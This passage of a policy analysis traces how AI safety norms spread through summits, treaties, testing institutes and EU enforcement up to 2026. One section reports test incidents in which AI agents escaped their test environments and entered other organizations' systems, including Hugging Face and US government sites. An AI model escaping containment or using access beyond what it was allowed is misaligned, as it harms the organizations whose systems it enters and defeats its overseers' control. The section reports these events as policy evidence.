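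China's international contact on AI safety increased in 2023. In May, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and other Chinese experts signed a one-sentence statement by CAIS that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that end in joint statements. Britain also invited China to the Bletchley summit, despite criticism at home, and Chinese officials and scientists were there when the first two safety institutes were announced.

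Participants in the next dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, discussed "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while governments are at odds. It also warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame "independent" experts for their own ends.

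At a conference in Beijing that June, the American physicist Max Tegmark brought up the idea of a safety institute, and several Chinese speakers welcomed it. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, although the official explanation mentioned employment and privacy, not loss of control. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. In September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a Chinese AI safety "network," and the association debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

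Singer and colleagues compare the Chinese body's structure, a network of existing institutions, with those of the Canadian, French and Indian institutes. China probably didn't copy the idea from France or India, because Zeng had shown his slide four months before those two countries announced their institutes. A network also suited the Chinese government, which could avoid choosing among the competing groups.

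Evidence shows that the experts helped found the association. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs a research center at Tsinghua University, introduced it in Paris as China's counterpart to the other institutes. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where Yao and Xue also work. Experts who had warned about these risks for years now had a platform with some government backing.

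The reason for that backing is less certain, but Singer and colleagues think the government mostly wanted to take part in international discussions about AI. They found no separate budget or research staff at the association, its website seemed to exist only in English, and it showed few signs of testing Chinese models. These features fit a body that represents China abroad better than one meant to change what Chinese developers do. World polity theorists would call this decoupling, while realists would say that China wanted a place in those discussions and the experts offered an easy way to get it.

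There are two signs of influence within China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. Chinese experts had helped adapt these commitments from promises that international developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI at which Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's experts may have influenced Xi's thinking. But the invited lecturer, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning, was not among the experts they credit with building the association, and the leaders of a country with powerful AI companies could see the risks for themselves. The claim that the experts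 changed what China requires of its developers remains unsupported.

Ideas from abroad also reach China without dialogue. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* follows Chinese coverage of four widely read essays on superintelligence. One of them, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for the United States to stay dominant through a government project like the Manhattan Project. A Chinese official who reads it might well conclude that China should hurry, so circulating writing about AI safety doesn't always spread a norm of restraint.

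### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to an international review of the science, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. The resulting International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. About a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, and a second followed in February 2026.

Under the UK government's published rules, the chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The 30 countries invited to Bletchley, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations can each nominate a member of an advisory panel. The panel comments on the text, and its members are supposed to promote the findings at home. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should look for consensus but describe disagreements among experts, and the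 report can record dissenting views.

The British government said these principles drew on practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while Bengio and his writers had full discretion over their text. They could publish findings that some governments disliked, but no government is committed to those findings. Britain paid for the work, and its AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat.

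The report has brought Chinese and Western experts into one process. Zeng sat on the panel for the first edition, and Zhang Ya-Qin, another leading Chinese scientist, was a senior adviser. A member of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that arranges safety discussions, helped write it. The report also gives officials a single place to find what experts agree on. The Australian government published it as *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) and presented it as scientific information to support policymaking.

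No state has been shown to cite the report in a law. The American order and the political agreement on the EU AI Act came before the interim version, and South Korea's parliament passed its act a month before the first full edition, so the report can't be the origin of the main early rules. A citation in a later law would be weak evidence of influence, since legislators often cite reports that support what they already intend to do. Better evidence would be a government dropping or rewriting a rule because of one of the report's findings. This is less likely because the report is cautious, describing the evidence and leaving the choice of policy to others.

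### Great-power competition and the limits of expert influence

Kalish (2025) is more pessimistic. His thesis, *Existential Risk*, uses Haas's theory to explain why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He finds that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but that competition between the two powers limited its effect. In the United States, early interest in regulation under Biden gave way to political division, pressure to deregulate and strategic competition. In China, experts took part in official institutions, but the government put ideological conformity and national security first.

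Kalish's cases end before the Chinese association appeared, and his study and that of Singer and colleagues mostly measure different things, so their accounts can both be true. Kalish looks for lasting influence on policy, while Singer and colleagues found a new institution but no new safety duties for developers. They differ more about the effect of competition. In Kalish's account, competition pushes experts aside, whereas in the Carnegie account, experts gained their opportunity from China's wish to be part of the conversation, which is itself a form of competition for status.

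Competition alone doesn't explain the American reversal very well either. The United States was already competing with China when Biden signed his order, and his administration had restricted chip exports a year before. The change of president explains the timing better, since Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Company lobbying may also account for part of what looks like state rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race, sometimes as an argument against safety rules.

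The chip export controls suggest a narrower version of Kalish's claim. Buchanan came from the same institutions as many supporters of AI safety, and the government adopted a policy he favored even though it came at considerable cost to American chipmakers. That policy was meant to slow China down, while advice to slow down American developers had much less success. On this evidence, governments still listen to experts when they are competing with a rival, but the rivalry affects which recommendations they accept.

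Experts also tend to lack authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* identifies the main problem as an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where people who know how to test frontier models often can't make rules, and those who can often lack that knowledge. Similarly, Britain's institute could find a dangerous ability in a model but had no power to stop its release.

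Contacts between American and Chinese researchers have outlasted American support for regulation. According to the 2026 China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down. In the essay's account, this research includes the scientists' dialogues and a bilateral glossary of AI terms. Such contacts can take a long time to affect policy, if they do at all. Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the ABM Treaty.

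## What states have signed, built and enforced on AI safety

By the end of 2026, more than eighty governments had signed a summit declaration on AI, and at least ten had an AI safety institute or something close to one. No government is known to have fined a frontier developer for neglecting safety. This decline from signing to enforcement is consistent with all the main theories, so more useful evidence comes from how the wording of the declarations changed, which states stayed out, and what governments did after AI systems broke into other organizations' computers in the summer of 2026.

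### Four summits and their wording on safety

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm is possible, and developers should test models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 states and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Some risks are severe, and governments will work on thresholds for them |
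| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states | Refused | Signed | Safety is one of several aims |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 states at the close | Signed | Signed | AI should be secure and trustworthy, largely through voluntary measures |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was the first of these statements and the most strongly worded. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misuse them or developers lose control of them. It gives the developers of these models a particular responsibility for safety, including through testing. The signatories included the United States and China, as well as Kenya, Rwanda, Chile and other states without a frontier developer. New Zealand joined a year later.

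A second Bletchley text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), had fewer supporters. In it, ten states, the EU and ten companies backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing. China had endorsed testing in general but took no part in this first arrangement for doing it. Its absence from the list doesn't show whether it declined or Britain left it out.

In Seoul, ministers promised to develop proposals by the next summit for thresholds at which a model's risks become too severe. The Paris summit produced no thresholds. Its statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and only noted the earlier promises. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the text had too little on national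 security and too little practical clarity on global governance.

The New Delhi declaration has the most state endorsements and the weakest safety commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls it nonbinding and reports that the United States and China both endorsed it. In Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), India's IT minister puts the number of endorsers at 86 countries and two international organizations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reprints the text, which opens with the belief that humanity should share AI's benefits.

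The power-based account fits this sequence fairly well, because the Trump administration signed only once the text required nothing it opposed. But the hosts had their own reasons to give safety less space. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have better access to AI. The growing number of signatures is also weaker evidence of diffusion because it partly reflects longer guest lists. Britain invited about thirty governments, and India invited far more.

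Safety was more prominent in a European declaration of October 2026. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* reports that a conference in Ireland adopted a "Dublin Declaration" on trustworthy, safe and sovereign AI in Europe. The declaration came after the summer's incidents, but European governments had used similar language for years.

### A treaty short of ratifications and a divided vote at the UN

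The Council of Europe, a 46-state organization separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

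The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count toward the three. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh's term for this, "expressive hard law." The convention is a treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments express support. Signing gains them some reputation and only obliges them to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

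The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime had the same rule for entering into force and took more than two and a half years to meet it, but states later relied on it heavily. Slow ratification of the AI convention therefore does not prove that the signatures were insincere. The convention's coverage is a better reason for doubt. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and requires governments to assess risks to them, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to them, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures." Even full ratification would therefore show only modest uptake of an AI safety norm.

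The UN General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts are to summarize evidence without prescribing policy, and their mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly set the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the experts: 117 states voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. Since no more than two experts may share a nationality, the two countries with the most frontier developers can supply at most four of the forty experts. The panel may influence the many governments that use AI, but it has few links to the governments that could restrain the developers.

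### Testing bodies that changed their names

States with an AI industry founded most of the early AI safety institutes. UNESCO's science councils followed roughly the opposite pattern, spreading widely among countries with few scientists.

| Founder | Announced or founded | Form and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | AI Security Institute since February 2025 |
| United States | November 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025 |
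| Japan | February 2024 | Government institute with staff from several agencies |
| European Union | 2024 | AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Role given to an existing university center |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Small office working through existing research bodies |
| France | January 2025 | Network of existing state bodies |
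| India | January 2025 | Network of universities and research centers |
| China | February 2025 | Association of existing institutes |
| Australia | November 2025 | Government institute, due to start work in 2026 |

Some of these bodies have few staff of their own. Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, although it had no dedicated institute. World polity theory predicts this sort of membership, but one case is weak evidence for the theory.

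The word "safety" has since become less common. The British government dropped it from its institute's name three days after Vance's speech in Paris. It said the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The timing suggests that the government wanted to please Washington. But the institute had worked mostly on such risks since it was founded, so its work changed less than the new name implies.

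The American mandate changed more. The Commerce Department told the renamed center to evaluate foreign models as well as American ones, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments, which is close to the opposite of spreading a norm. The center still tests models for hacking and biological risks, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

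In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. No member closed its testing body. The governments apparently dropped the "safety" label but kept testing, which is the reverse of decoupling, where states adopt a norm formally without putting it into practice.

### Laws in force and promises in Washington

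South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so a lack of fines in 2026 would not show whether officials will enforce the law. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but no court can enforce it, though a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

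The European Union has the strongest powers. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, get access to models and order developers to reduce risks. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

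The EU AI Office has few staff to supervise general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to impose penalties, says it has more than a hundred technical staff.

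### The summer's incidents and the response in Brussels

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could exploit security flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how an agent used an unknown flaw to escape its test environment, reach the internet and enter systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had accessed other organizations' systems. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

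These events are useful for testing what caused a policy because their dates are known. They can't have caused a policy that a government settled before July, but later policies may be responses to the events themselves, to experts or campaigners who cited them as evidence, or to companies that wanted certain kinds of rules.

The EU's powers took effect on 2 August, a date the AI Act had fixed two years earlier, so they were not a response to the summer's events. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office first used those powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. This probably wasn't a response either, since a new regulator could be expected to begin with such requests anyway.

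Later steps are easier to connect to the incidents. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents, and a spokesman replied that the law was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents, including how many had happened and which had affected Europe.

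Press accounts disagree about the order of events. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's requests to the incidents. But the topics Virkkunen listed that month, such as outside evaluation and monitoring, match the general questions that had gone to all the largest developers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), based on a meeting with her in Lisbon, separates the general requests from the incident questions and dates the incident questions to 6 November, while Bloomberg's sources date them to October.

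Experts may have influenced these requests too. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen convened the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October and that the AI Office followed its advice. That was too late to influence the August requests, but the advice could have influenced the questions about the incidents. This claim is plausible by the standard applied to earlier expert influence, but to show it, a researcher would need the panel's advice and the questions officials had drafted before they received it.

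Virkkunen also told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies had filed reports but sometimes didn't know themselves what their agents were doing. The legal duty to report incidents had produced reports, but the regulator still lacked an overall picture.

It is unclear whether the companies broke the law. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers the incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the exemption ends if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

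The EU moved faster on a harm with obvious victims. Around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real women and children, and within months EU legislators agreed to ban AI systems that make such images without consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. On the same day, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps under a different law. This fits Keck and Sikkink's argument about bodily harm and short causal chains. The ban was also easier to agree on because few companies would defend the practice.

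### Who Washington listened to

American companies had more visible influence on the accord than experts or NGOs did. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of development, and cooperation among governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to accept such evaluators too. Seventeen days later the companies signed the accord, which included outside auditors but nothing about slowing development.

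The sequence suggests that the administration took up the least restrictive part of what the companies offered. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* shows that one signatory had called for binding regulation earlier in September, so the administration did not simply do what the companies asked. The companies may have expected that request to fail, or preferred one national law to different rules in every state. Safety researchers had recommended outside audits for years, so the idea may have come from them, but no published evidence shows that they or any NGO helped draft the accord.

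Alarm over the incidents probably explains why the White House acted in September, but it can't explain everything American officials did. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies that autumn. News of the probe came after the Hugging Face attack, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

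### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China reached their main agreement on AI at a summit in Washington in late September. AI was also among the subjects of trade talks a few days before, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). It also announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which Berkowitz describes as regular in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

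The dialogue's aims sound much like AI safety norms. Before the presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

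The two sides described the outcome of the November meeting in Shenzhen differently. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the talks brought no major breakthrough and that Washington had not yet published its account.

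Neither government gave up much. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

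Dialogue between the United States and China on AI predates the incidents. Officials from the two countries held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November. A channel for reporting incidents is a closer match to the events of 2026, but it also resembles an earlier expert proposal. In Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for agreements on how governments would prepare for AI emergencies.

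Expert influence on the channel is therefore plausible, but nobody has identified anyone who took the scientists' proposal into the talks, and two governments that already have military hotlines could have thought of another one without help. As expected, the two countries started with a modest agreement, which is consistent with both Haas's view and the realists'.

### What access civil society had

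The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists civil society groups among those invited to Bletchley. Groups with quite different concerns attended, including the Future of Life Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The second day's statement on safety testing names ten companies as supporters but no NGOs.

NGOs also had a limited role in negotiating the Council of Europe convention. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* says that representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part as observers. But in January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that, at the request of the United States, governments had moved the drafting to a group without observers. The NGOs could comment on drafts but were not present when states bargained over the wording.

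The UN process is more open at the start than at the end. More than 2,600 people applied for the forty places on the scientific panel, but the Secretary-General chose the candidates and governments voted on them. The Global Dialogue admits companies, researchers and NGOs as well as governments, but it produces a non-binding summary written by its chairs.

Civil society has gained its largest official role in Brussels. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one from a company and the other an NGO official, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. The separate scientific panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied existential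 risk at Cambridge, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, the NGO that helped Rwanda with its AI policy. Haas expects experts to use official posts like these. It is too early to say what the new appointees have done with theirs, since the panel first met in person on 23 November.

NGOs had no formal role in the meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September.

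### Scoring the seven predictions

The scores below are provisional, because most of the time limits have years to run.

| Prediction | Score at the end of 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording spreads fast, even to states without developers | Borne out so far | Fewer than a hundred states using it by about 2033 |
| 2. Enforcement lags far behind wording | Borne out so far | Most states with developers or large markets applying a law by late 2028 |
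| 3. States with more INGO and IGO ties adopt sooner | Untestable so far | A study that allows for wealth, EU membership and summit invitations |
| 4. States without the capability accept restraint first | Untestable so far | A binding halt or cap on the most capable models |
| 5. Experts matter most when they agree, officials are uncertain and experts hold posts | Borne out so far, in few cases | Equally detailed rules from governments that shut experts out |
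| 6. Adoption speeds up when an IGO sends advisers | Untestable so far | An IGO that advises some willing governments on testing and not others |
| 7. Uptake falls when leading states withdraw | Contradicted so far | Repeals, closures or abandoned enforcement by early 2028 |

The first score depends on what counts as AI safety language. Thirty states signed the Bletchley or Seoul text, and the 21 EU members that signed neither are covered by an EU law on models with systemic risk, for a total of 51. A looser standard would count every UN member, because all of them accepted the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in a General Assembly resolution of March 2024. Even the strict count includes Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia, so the wording has clearly reached beyond the states developing frontier AI and their closest allies.

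The evidence so far fits Prediction 2, but partly because the laws are new. Rich states also have the gap, including those that wrote the declarations, which suggests that Drezner's sham standards explain it better than weak capacity does. But the EU's 36 evaluators suggest that a rich regulator can lack capacity too. If the Commission fines a company in 2027, the prediction would still hold for most states, but it would be harder to call the European standard a sham.

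The summits may make prediction 3 harder to test. A state could sign at Bletchley only if Britain invited it, and Britain probably preferred states with many international ties. A regression would then link ties to signing even if ties had no effect on a state's willingness to sign. There are also still far too few testing bodies for statistical analysis.

No state has accepted a binding halt or cap, so prediction 4 cannot be tested. By Bessent's account, the two leading powers agreed in the Shenzhen talks on a mutual restraint on how armies use AI. This is not a counterexample, because the agreement did not cover which models companies may build and neither side has published a binding text.

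The evidence for prediction 5 comes mostly from Britain's institute and the EU's code of practice, where experts had published designs and then took official roles. In the United States, which is a partial comparison, experts lost much of their access after January 2025, and no detailed federal rules followed. But the same election caused both, so the comparison can't isolate the experts' contribution. South Korea may count against the prediction, depending on who shaped its law.

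Prediction 6 cannot be tested because no IGO has promoted a standard model of pre-release testing. UNESCO has consultants, but they advise on AI ethics, and the UN panel's mandate bars it from prescribing a testing model.

The result for prediction 7 is surprising. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and his government refused to sign the Paris summit declaration the next month. Over the following two years, Australia founded an institute, South Korea put its law into force, and the EU began to enforce its rules on American companies despite complaints from the US government. No country closed its testing body. This may be partly because the American withdrawal was incomplete, since the United States kept its institute under another name and returned to some safety commitments in September 2026.

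The American retreat may have led other governments to delay AI rules, an effect that the wording of prediction 7 does not cover. Britain's governing party promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration, and the government's update on AI in September 2026 still listed no such bill. The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to the end of 2027 and later, although European companies had also wanted the delay. Repeals and closures are easier to count than laws that governments quietly decide not to propose. If leading states influence others mainly by discouraging new laws, the score for prediction 7 is too harsh.
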